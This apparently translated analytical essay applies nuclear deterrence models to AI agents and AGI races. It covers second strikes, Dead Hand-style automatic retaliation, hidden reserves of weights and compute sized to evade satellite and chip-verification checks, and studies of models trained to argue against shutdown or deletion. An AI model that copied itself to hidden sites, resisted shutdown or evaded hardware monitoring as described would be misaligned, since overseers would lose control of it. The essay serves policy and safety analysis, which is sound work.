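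Silos protect a force differently. Everyone knows where they are, but destroying them takes many warheads. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026), from a conservative American think tank, argues that without silos an enemy could destroy the bombers on their bases and the submarines in port with relatively few weapons. This protection depends on the attacker using up its warheads. A well-guarded data centre doesn't use up an attacker's copies, because a copy that fails to get in can try somewhere else. The data centre protects the rest of the force only if breaking in requires the attacker to reveal a valuable route or spend time it can't spare.

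Wohlstetter describes the "fail-safe" procedure, in which American bombers took off on a warning with orders to return unless told to go on. Nobody could reliably recall a missile, so the decision to launch one had to wait for much clearer evidence. Similarly, an agent could respond to a warning by starting extra copies or moving its weights to new sites, then reverse this if the warning proved false. But an opponent that noticed a sudden search for hardware might take it for the start of an attack.

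An agent with a safe stock of weights and compute has less need to respond to warnings, because if it can rebuild its force within a day, it can take a few hours to find out what happened. A commander whose missiles may be gone within minutes has a strong reason to launch before he is sure he is under attack.

### Retaliation without orders

A copy that stops hearing from the rest of its force can't easily tell whether the others are gone or just slow to answer. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) deals with a strict version of this problem. It proves that if messages can take any length of time to arrive, no procedure can guarantee that a group of computers reaches a common decision when even one of them might fail. Harvard's lecture notes *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility* add that a procedure may still cope with many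 failures, but not with every possible one.

Engineers usually handle this by setting a time limit and treating any longer silence as a failure. If the decision is whether to retaliate, applying that limit amounts to guessing whether a war has started.

The Soviet Union tried to solve the problem by arranging its retaliation in advance. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes the system, based on interviews with Russians who designed and operated it. In a crisis, the general staff would send a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles. If the station's instruments then detected both nuclear explosions nearby and a break in communications with the general staff, it would send a launch order to special rockets on its own. These would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour and transmit the order directly to the missiles,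 without help from local crews.

Accounts differ on how automatic the Soviet Dead Hand was. Blair says only a small team had to be present to carry out mechanical procedures. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes one man in a hidden bunker with the authority to launch. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, calls the system automatic or semi-automatic, depending on its setting.

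The journalist Nicholas Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), says that the Soviets built the system partly "to deter themselves". Leaders who know that retaliation will happen even if they die have less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, so in that respect the system made a mistaken first strike less likely. But Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know and clearly rose in a crisis.

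An agent's owner could do something similar by telling a hidden reserve to attack if it stops receiving a regular signal. This would meet the fourth condition even if no command survived. But it would be much more prone to mistakes than the Soviet system, because a cyberattack may look just like a power cut, an expired password or a broken cable, while a nuclear explosion produces light, shock and radiation that are hard to confuse with anything else.

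Requiring several warning signs helps much less if the signs are related. Suppose each sign appears by mistake on one day in a hundred. A reserve that acts on a single sign would attack by mistake about every 100 days. If it waits for two unrelated signs to appear on the same day, the average gap between mistakes grows to about 27 years. But if one time in ten a mistaken sign appears on the same day as the other, perhaps because the same network failure causes both, the gap is less than three years.

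Prearranged retaliation also conflicts with the emergency switches that AI companies are building. If a company pauses all its agents because one is misbehaving, their signals stop just as they would after an enemy attack, and a reserve that relies on those signals could retaliate. The company could notify the reserve before each pause, but an opponent that learned how to send that notice could switch off the retaliation before attacking. If both sides have such reserves, retaliation set off by a false alarm on one side could trigger the other side's reserve.

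These arrangements may still tempt owners, because threats from a surviving force work only if the opponent believes them. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders of rival states, and the opposing model backed down after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. The few successes came from models that had already shown they would follow through. A strong arsenal was not enough. Automatic retaliation doesn't depend on a reputation for following through, but it deters only opponents who know about it. The Soviets kept their system secret, partly because they feared the Americans would find a way to disable it.

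### The claim that there is no second strike

All of this assumes that the victim of a first strike can still retaliate. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the loser of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work humans can, would have no credible second strike.

Tan starts with a nuclear standoff. A side that waits survives, which counts as zero. A side that strikes first pays a cost I, which is not the stability index but the money already sunk into the attack. With probability π it disarms the enemy and gains a prize worth V. Otherwise the enemy retaliates, and the attacker suffers a catastrophe that costs D. Striking pays only if the prize is greater than

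V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

With illustrative values of 10 for I, 1,000 for D and 0.5 for π, the threshold is 1,020. If D doubles, the threshold rises to 2,020. If D stays at 1,000 but the enemy protects its missiles so well that π drops to 0.1, the threshold rises to 9,100. Both a worse war and a safer second strike discourage an attack, as deterrence theory predicts.

In the AGI race, π is the chance that the AGI does what its makers intend. Let s be the share of the prize that goes to the side that doesn't deploy first. (Tan calls it S, which here already stands for the second strike.) The two sides then receive

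Leader: (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: sπV − (1 − π)D

An AGI that escapes control harms everyone, so the expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. It cancels out when a side compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than

I/((1 − 2s)π)

Tan sets s close to zero, because the winner would dominate the loser in every field, including war. With the same numbers, the threshold is then only 20, however large D is. For example, if the prize is worth 500, deploying has an expected value of −260 and letting the rival deploy has one of −500. So both sides deploy, even though both expect to lose by it. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens, here 20 to 1,020, the "suicide region".

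Copies that persist could change this result. Suppose the loser keeps a force that meets all four conditions with probability u, and that its retaliation would cost the winner R. (If the AGI has escaped control, both sides are already ruined, so retaliation makes no difference.) With s at zero, this extension of Tan's model raises the threshold to

I/π + uR

If u is 0.3 and R is 1,000, the threshold rises from 20 to 320. D still cancels out, but R doesn't, because only the winner bears it. In Tan's own analysis, a financial penalty for deploying an unsafe AGI similarly raises the threshold because it falls on the leader alone.

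The result therefore depends on whether u is close to zero. Even if the loser's stored weights survive, the other three conditions could fail. The surviving copies would be of the weaker model, and an AGI that dominated every field could take over the loser's compute and repair the flaws that gave the loser its routes. Tan's assumption that s is about zero determines the result, because it amounts to assuming that the winner can do all this before the loser reacts.

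The loser could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, though, so Tan's assumption holds between nuclear powers only if the winner disables those too. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues that this would be very difficult even for an early superintelligence. Governments can keep nuclear command systems physically separate from other networks, and an attempt to jam every launcher with tiny drones could leave dozens of warheads working. An article in Lawfare makes a similar point about the weapons themselves, which are simple enough that the first ones contained no computers.

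The blogger pimpale, however, points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that in peacetime most of a country's arsenal sits in known places, so an attacker would need to find only a few submarines and hit everything else quickly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises a concern about how slowly countries can replace those submarines. The United States began building the first submarine of its new Columbia class in 2020, expected to finish it in 2031, and plans to use the class until late in the century. In that time, AI might find a weakness that nobody could fix quickly. According to Kristensen and Korda, the Columbia programme is already running about 17 months late.

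Still, the attacker would have to find nearly all of the submarines. Each operational American submarine carries about 80 warheads, so missing one could leave R very large.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose acting on this uncertainty. Drawing on the developments that made the Cold War more stable, they argue that the United States should make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons. In the extended version of Tan's model, that would raise u and therefore the prize needed to make rushing worthwhile. But a rival would have to believe that u had risen, and it can't see inside the data centres.

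## What replaces retaliatory damage

Retaliation deters an attacker only if it destroys something the attacker wants to keep. In the nuclear model, that meant cities, industry and national leaders. An AI agent has no cities of its own, and much of what it does have is files it can restore from a backup.

### What an agent could lose

Compute is the clearest candidate. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that a legal penalty can deter an AI agent directly only if it gets in the way of what the agent is trying to achieve. Agents with very different goals all need money, energy and above all compute. So they propose a new kind of company, the A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It would hold money and compute in its own name, which would give a court something to take away. Two hostile agents have no court between them, but each could attack the other's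 compute, which would also get in the way of the other's goals.

An attack can also delay an agent. If it has to finish a piece of research before a rival does, a week without running copies may matter more than the loss of any file.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to argue against its own shutdown or replacement by pointing to concrete losses, such as its accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is further training on example answers.) Because the researchers chose this behaviour, it isn't evidence of what other models want, but it suggests what an agent might have to lose. An agent that expects an attack can copy its context in advance, but not the trust of a cloud company that rents it hardware. If an attack makes the agent look dangerous, the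 company may close its account permanently.

Finally, an agent may care about the people it serves. If it works for a government and shares the government's priorities, it stands to lose everything the government does, including cities, and the nuclear model applies almost unchanged. But an agent that makes its own decisions may give those people less weight than its operators would, and an agent that no one controls may not serve anyone.

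### Whether deleting a copy is a loss

How much an agent minds losing a copy may depend on what it takes itself to be. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained versions of five openly released models to identify as their weights, a running process, a family of related models, a goal or a set of preferences, using 1,200 short dialogues for each identity. The dialogues expressed no wishes or intentions.

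The researchers then described a plan to shut the model down, delete its weights and hand its work to a substitute. The table gives the share of responses that approved the plan, averaged over the five models.

| What the model learned to call "I" | Substitute is an identical copy | Substitute is an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original models) | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 74% | 18% |
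| Its model family | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% |
| Its running process | 11% | 5% |

A model that identified with its weights usually accepted deletion if the same weights survived elsewhere, but it refused 45 percentage points more often than the original models did when a plan would have deleted every copy. Losing one copy would matter little to an agent like this as long as others survived, so an opponent would have to threaten all of them at once to deter it. An agent that identified with its running process would lose something each time a copy stopped, even if thousands of others kept running.

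The models were answering multiple-choice questions about imagined situations and could not act on their answers, but the results show how easily an owner might change what its agent is afraid of losing. No one could have made a Soviet leader stop caring about Moscow with 1,200 short dialogues, and American planners would probably have noticed such a change.

AI companies have said little about this. Hao and Ho note that OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, tells them not to pursue self-preservation as an end in itself. The spec doesn't define "self". An agent that followed this rule would mind losing copies only because the loss hindered its work, so threatening the work, or the people who wanted it done, would deter it more than threatening its copies.

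### Adding backups to the cost equations

Let b be the share of damage that the victim can undo from backups. If each attack does only 1 − b as much lasting harm, then k(1 − b) replaces k in the cost equations:

C1 = (1 − e^(−k(1−b)S) + L e^(−k(1−b)F)) / (1 + L)

C2 is the same as C1 with F and S swapped. This adaptation was made for this translation, and the values of b here are illustrative. The table applies the adaptation to both sides of the worked nuclear exchange, with F = 900, S = 438 and L = 0.5. The last column compares C1 with the cost of peace, 0.33.

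| Share undone from backups (b) | C1 | C2 | Index (I) | C1 minus the cost of peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The cost of peace comes from Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*. A side that doesn't fight suffers no damage, but it also does none of the damage it wanted to do, so its cost is

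C0 = L / (1 + L)

(Canavan calls this x, which has another meaning here.) As b approaches 1, attacks leave no lasting damage on either side, and both C1 and C2 approach C0. War is then no worse than peace, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters anyone, even though the index approaches 1, which normally means that a pair of forces is stable.

The index does not capture this because C1 and C2 are both costs of fighting. Their ratio measures whether it is better to go first or second once war is certain. Comparing C1 with C0 would show whether it is better to have no war.

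Canavan's 2001 note makes this comparison for two equal sides, each with 500 vulnerable missiles and 250 that the enemy can't hit. With L at 0.6, the cost of peace is 0.38. C1 falls as the sides load more warheads onto each vulnerable missile, and it drops below the cost of peace at about 3.5 warheads. Each side would then rather strike than do nothing, and has to fear that the other would too. Canavan finds that uncertainty about who would strike first can still restrain them. With five warheads per missile, C1 is 0.33 but C2 is 0.74, so a side would start a confrontation only if it was more than 88 percent sure of striking first.

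Setting C1 below C0 and rearranging gives a simple rule. Attacking costs less than peace whenever

L > (1 − e^(−kS)) / (1 − e^(−kF))

The right-hand side is the share of its own value that the attacker loses, divided by the share of the enemy's value that it destroys. In the worked exchange that is 35 percent divided by 59 percent, or 0.60, so a side with L = 0.5 slightly prefers peace. With nearly complete backups on both sides, the threshold falls to S/F, which is 0.49, and the same side very slightly prefers war. Varying L hardly changed the index in this exchange, but in this condition it determines whether there is a war.

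If L is zero, peace costs nothing, and both C1 and C2 shrink towards zero as b rises. The index then approaches 0.49 instead of 1, which looks like a strong incentive to strike even though being struck would cost almost nothing.

Unequal backups are more dangerous. Suppose one side can undo 90 percent of the damage it suffers and its opponent can undo none, with everything else as in the worked exchange. The protected side's C1 falls from 0.37 to 0.16, about half the cost of peace, so it has a strong reason to attack. Yet its index is 0.60, almost the same as before, and the opponent's rises from 0.61 to 0.76. The product of the two indices, which Kent's group used for unequal sides, rises from 0.37 to 0.46, so a planner who ranked forces by it would count the change as an improvement.

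The average value of b also doesn't show which things a backup can restore. Suppose an agent values 1,000 things equally and can fully restore 900 of them. If the opponent spreads 438 attacks at random, the lasting damage is about 4 percent of the total. If the opponent knows which 100 are irreplaceable and attacks only those, the lasting damage is nearly 10 percent. So each side gains by learning what the other can't restore and by hiding what it can't restore itself. As more of an agent's property becomes restorable, the targets that would cause lasting damage are increasingly hardware and people.

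### Threatening the AI project itself

The best-known proposal for deterrence in AI, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on a threat to a country's most advanced AI project. It is about governments, mainly those of the United States and China. If only one country had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, that country might use it to dominate all the others, or might lose control of it, which would endanger them too. Rivals would therefore try to stop the project early, first with covert sabotage, then with open cyberattacks, and finally with physical strikes. A government that expected this would not start the project. The proposal calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

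In Canavan's terms, MAIM is mostly a claim about C0, the cost of doing nothing. In the nuclear model, a side that does nothing only forgoes harm it would have liked to inflict. If doing nothing could mean domination by a rival, C0 becomes very large, and even an attack with a high cost may look better than waiting.

Critics doubt that such threats would deter anyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours an international halt to advanced AI development, lists seven conditions for deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025). One is a red line, a clear threshold that a rival must not cross. Hendrycks suggests drawing it where thousands of AIs do AI research without people. MIRI replies that this leaves very little time to react, and that companies approach this point in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual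 sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a missile launch, by contrast, is hard to mistake for anything else.

A government would also have to know when a rival had reached the line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal assumes. MAIM's supporters expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but MIRI calls this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to respond to something it can't detect.

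A state may also be unwilling to attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, so China might decide that sabotaging an American project was too risky. Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

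MIRI also raises the problem of backups. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may well notice sabotage and can go back to the last good version. For the model itself, b would be close to 1. Damage to processors lasts longer, but MIRI cites an estimate that even Stuxnet damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, both sides kept sabotaging each other and kept developing AI, but more slowly. MIRI doubts that a delay would deter a government that thought world domination was at stake.

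Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise the most interesting objection. A country loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is attacked. If it would lose nothing else, it might as well defy the threat.

### The reply, and how sabotage differs from retaliation

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if no one had proposed MAIM. They expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to interrupt it. They also think that vague red lines can deter. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough attack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive, and no rival has tested the threshold.

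In reply to Rehman's objection, they argue that the threats would be useful even against a country determined to go ahead. It would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research, and it might choose less alarming methods. This is a fair answer if the aim is to slow a rival down, but it is less convincing as an account of deterrence because the rival still builds superintelligence, only later.

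Hendrycks and Khoja also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation. Under MAIM, a government attacks because a rival's project looks dangerous, whether or not the rival has attacked anyone. The attacker doesn't need a force that can survive a first strike, and the victim doesn't need to know who attacked it, since any project would face the same risk.

In the first-strike model, sabotage under MAIM is a first strike on the opponent's compute. Nuclear deterrence rested on both sides knowing that a first strike would fail to disarm the other, and Mazarr says MAIM "inverts the true logic" of that arrangement. Sabotage is also easier to trigger by mistake than retaliation, because the planner has to judge how close a rival is to something nobody has built before, rather than whether an attack has happened.

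MAIM also depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says security would have to be good enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model, but poor enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became too hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise countries not to protect their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Mazarr instead advises countries to hide, disperse and harden their AI systems, keep the ability to retaliate, and promise not to attack each other's progress.

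Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with Mazarr largely about how fast AI will advance. They think automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would be worth a war. If Mazarr is right, C0 stays low and governments have little reason for sabotage. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, protecting data centres might not calm a government that believes it is about to lose its last chance to act.

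Oscar Delaney of IAPS estimated how likely MAIM is, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He put the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power at about 70 percent, the chance that it would then act at 60 percent, and the chance that the United States would back down at 60 percent. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would slow AI development by at least six months.

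### Whether L means anything for an agent

Canavan describes L as a measure of a side's aggressiveness. For a government, it stands for a mixture of anger, ambition and military doctrine. An agent built to run a warehouse has no reason to want another agent harmed, so its L could be zero.

L could still be above zero if the agent's operators told it to weaken an opponent, or if the two agents were competing for the same limited compute or customers. Competition makes harming the opponent useful even to an agent with no ill will, because one's loss is the other's gain. The part of L that comes from competition might disappear if the agents stopped competing, and it could rise sharply during a shortage of processors.

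An agent with L = 0 would never accept a loss to start a war of this kind, because it would gain nothing from the damage. It would also have no reason to take revenge, so an opponent that knows this would be tempted to attack it.

### Would an agent carry out the threat?

Canavan's 2001 note works out what a side gains by retaliating after it has been hit. Its own losses have already happened and retaliation can't reverse them. Its only gain is the damage it does to the attacker, which is worth

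C0 × (1 − e^(−kS))

When L = 0, both C0 and the gain are zero. In Canavan's model, the victim retaliates because its missiles have no other use. An agent's surviving copies could instead rebuild its force or protect its remaining sites, and a route it uses to retaliate may stop working.

In the worked exchange, retaliating is worth about 0.12 on the model's cost scale. If the attacker can undo 90 percent of the damage, that falls to 0.014. If using the survivors to rebuild is worth 0.05, an illustrative figure, the victim would retaliate against an attacker without backups but not against one with good backups. The attacker's backups would protect it from damage and also make its victim less likely to retaliate.

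However, retaliation between agents can have a practical purpose that it lacked in the nuclear model, where the attacker's silos were already empty. An agent's copies can attack again, so removing them might end the war, and even an agent with L = 0 has a reason to do that. But this retaliation would target the attacker's forces, and an attacker that can restart its copies from a backup may not fear losing them very much.

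An owner could also train its agent to retaliate whatever the cost, or set up retaliation in advance, as the Soviet Union did. Deterrence would then depend on whether opponents believed in the training, and the owner could reverse it as easily as Hao and Ho changed their models' answers. The owner could instead give its agent a stronger desire to harm opponents, which would make it retaliate more readily. But with good backups on both sides of the worked exchange, an agent with L above about 0.5 would also prefer attacking to peace.

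## Counting copies and identifying their owner

Every calculation so far takes the size of both forces as known. Kent's group could assume this because the United States and the Soviet Union watched each other's missiles closely and, from the 1970s, signed treaties that made the counting easier. An agent would have much less information about whether its opponent could retaliate, and the victim of an attack might not know who launched it.

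### How treaties counted missiles

Negotiators counted launchers, meaning silos and the launch tubes on submarines, because satellites could see them. Digging a silo was slow and conspicuous, and submarines had to come back to port. In the SALT I agreement of 1972, both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them.

Satellites couldn't see how many warheads a missile carried, so later treaties relied on counting rules. Under START I, signed in 1991, every missile of a given type counted as carrying the same number of warheads. New START, which ran from 2011 to 2026, gave every missile its own identification number and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

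None of these treaties limited warheads in storage, which are small and easy to hide. Negotiators could accept this because a warhead can't reach its target without a missile or a bomber.

### Copies are uncountable, but compute is not

Stored copies of an agent are even harder to count than stored warheads, because anyone who has the weights can make another copy without leaving a trace. An inspector who finds 50 copies learns only that there are at least 50.

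Running copies are also hard to count. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest keeping a model's weights inside one well-guarded data centre and monitoring that centre closely. This might work for an owner who wants rivals to be able to count its copies, but not for openly released weights.

Compute is the better candidate for inspectors to count, as they counted launchers in nuclear arms control. They could visit data centres, count the processors and leave cameras to make sure none went missing. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this immediately if they agreed to let each other in. Governments would track processors from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, since only a few companies make the parts.

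*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how far such tracking could go. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. More work could probably trace many of the rest, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. If each were as powerful as an H100, a million chips could run about 31,000 copies of Kimi K3, more than half the upper limit estimated earlier for OpenAI's whole fleet.

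Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what makes a building detectable with the earlier figure of 32 H100s per running copy.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Running copies of Kimi K3 | What an observer could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | About 310 | Cooling equipment far too large for the building |
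| 1,000 | 1 MW | About 31 | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | About 3 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Satellites can reliably find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them. This limit comes from a single study, in which a classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, so intelligence agencies may do better. But the hidden reserve described earlier, with 200 copies on 6,400 processors, would be under the limit even at a single site, and its owner could divide it among 64 containers.

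Even a perfect count of processors gives only an upper limit on the number of running copies. Inspectors could adopt a counting rule, like START I's rule for warheads, and treat every 32 H100s as one copy. But if better software halves the compute that a copy needs, the same processors can hold twice as many copies, and inspectors would see no change.

### What checks built into hardware could show

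Several proposals would have chips report to inspectors. In the simplest, a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which sends back a reply signed with a secret key. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip's owner can make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, this can show that a chip is still in its region without revealing its exact location.

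Engineers have already built a rudimentary location check for the H100 chip, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). The Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require such checks on exported AI chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. The chip industry's trade association called the requirement "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

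*Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that such a system is affordable and would give investigators useful leads, but has significant shortcomings. One weakness is that somebody with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key and have another device answer in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by small quirks of its hardware instead. Their method identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, though only in small tests.

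A location check doesn't show what a chip is doing, which is what an opponent most wants to know. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones most useful for treaties are the least developed. Meters inside the chip that count its calculations could take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95 percent accuracy in data centres whose operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

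Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check what AI chips are doing. One uses security features inside the chips, and two attach outside devices that read network traffic or measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. Many of the technical parts don't exist yet, and the system is meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. The 1,000 copies in the earlier example would need 32,000 H100s, but only for the five days of their attack, so inspectors might not find out what the chips had been doing until the war was over.

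Governments would also have to trust the equipment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers attaching a sealed "guarantee processor" to each AI chip to check what it does. If two rival blocs don't trust each other's engineers, each could supply one of two processors, and the device would lock itself whenever their results differed. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand, and a cheat had tampered with 1,000 devices, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one.

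The same sampling has only a 0.1 percent chance of catching a single altered device, and Aarne and Petrie note that one may be enough to smuggle a model out. Inspections are therefore much better at detecting a large amount of secret compute than one stolen copy.

### The reserve that nobody believes in

A hidden reserve deters only an opponent who believes it exists. An agent with no reserve could also claim to have one, so a claim alone is weak evidence. Proof would be more convincing but might help the opponent find the reserve.

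Governments face the same problem with weapons that work only while they are secret. According to Green and Long's *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. American leaders kept this quiet for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines harder to track. The Soviets did so after a spy ring revealed the secret, and the United States took years to recover part of its tracking ability.

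The extended version of Tan's model gives a way to put numbers on the dilemma. In that model, a side rushes to deploy its AI only if the prize is worth more than I/π + uR, where u is the chance that the loser can still retaliate and R is what the retaliation would cost the winner. But the winner acts on what it believes. If β (beta) is the probability it assigns to the reserve being real, the threshold becomes

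I/π + βuR

This adaptation was made for this translation, and its inputs are illustrative. With the earlier values of 20 for I/π, 0.3 for u and 1,000 for R, the threshold is still 320 if β is 1. It falls to 80 if the rival thinks there is only a one in five chance that the reserve is real (β = 0.2).

Suppose the owner offers proof that raises β to 0.9 but also contains clues that reduce u to 0.2. The threshold rises to 200, so the proof was worth giving. If the proof reveals the location and u falls to 0.02, the threshold drops to about 40 even if β is 1, and the owner should have withheld it.

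Green and Long (2020) conclude in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when the opponent may struggle to respond. Their conclusion suggests using these two conditions to decide what to reveal.

By these tests, an agent loses little by revealing that its reserve includes spare copies of its weights, which are easy to replace. It can also reveal how much compute it has, but not where. It should keep its routes into the opponent's systems secret, because the opponent can close one with a single repair. An agent that constantly finds new routes could still reveal one as a demonstration.

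Green and Long also describe a way around the choice. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective while apparently feeding them false information about how they worked. As of 1988, the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet countermeasure.

Complete secrecy can also make a reserve less reliable. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, notes that a weapon tends to perform poorly if its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. If an owner never runs its reserve copies for fear of being noticed, they may no longer work with the current software, and the owner wouldn't find out until it needed them.

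### Proving a reserve without locating it

Cryptography can partly solve this problem. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The system in *TeleSparse* (2025) lets a model's owner prove that it holds weights that produce a given output from a given input, while keeping the weights secret. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof for large language models that an auditor can check with less computing power than the owner has.

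An agent could use intermediaries to send a proof that it has its own weights, so the proof wouldn't reveal where the weights are. But the opponent probably already assumes that the agent has its weights somewhere, and one copy can produce any number of these proofs. Storage networks such as Filecoin use another kind of proof, which requires each copy to be encoded differently so that one can't stand in for another. That would show that an owner pays for enough disk space for 50 copies, but not that the disks are in different buildings.

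It is harder to prove that a reserve of compute exists without exposing it. Each processor could delay its reply to a location check, which would show only that it was somewhere within a very wide circle. But the opponent may be watching the networks that carry the 6,400 replies, and the replies might come from processors it already knows about.

In 1979 the Carter administration proposed to shuttle 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters and to open the shelters from time to time, so that Soviet satellites could check the total without the United States revealing where the missiles were kept. The Reagan administration cancelled the plan in 1981. An agent's owner could similarly declare 20 sites, keep the reserve running at two of them and move it around. But the shelters were meant to protect the missiles by making the Soviets use up thousands of warheads on empty shelters. An attacker whose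 copies aren't used up can attack all 20 sites, so moving the reserve protects it only if each site requires its own route.

An agent could prove that it has the weights and, less convincingly, the compute. It couldn't prove that it has a working route without endangering that route, and it couldn't prove that its survivors would know when to act.

### Who attacked?

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, October 2025) describes an exercise RAND ran to see how American officials might respond to a large cyberattack if they didn't know who was behind it. RAND ran the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, the players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 players across the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

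In the first turn, the players learned that an attack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Similar attacks were happening around the world. Nobody told them who was responsible. The second turn was set a week later. By then, investigators had concluded that AI agents under nobody's control had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

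The players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to act before China could move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its help. They found some steps that made sense in every case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

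RAND's designers deliberately withheld the attacker's identity, so the exercise shows how much depends on correct attribution but not how hard attribution would be in practice.

Attribution would probably be hard, because identifying the model wouldn't identify the owner. In the 2025 hacking campaign described earlier, a Chinese group used an American model. Copies of an open-weight model could belong to almost anyone.

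Mistakes weaken a retaliatory threat in two ways. A guilty side may escape punishment, and an innocent side may suffer it, which leaves that side with less to gain by staying innocent. Let a be the chance that the victim correctly blames a side that attacks. Let g be the chance that somebody else attacks if that side holds back, and m the chance that the victim then blames it by mistake. If retaliation costs R, the threat adds this much to the cost of attacking:

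R(a − gm)

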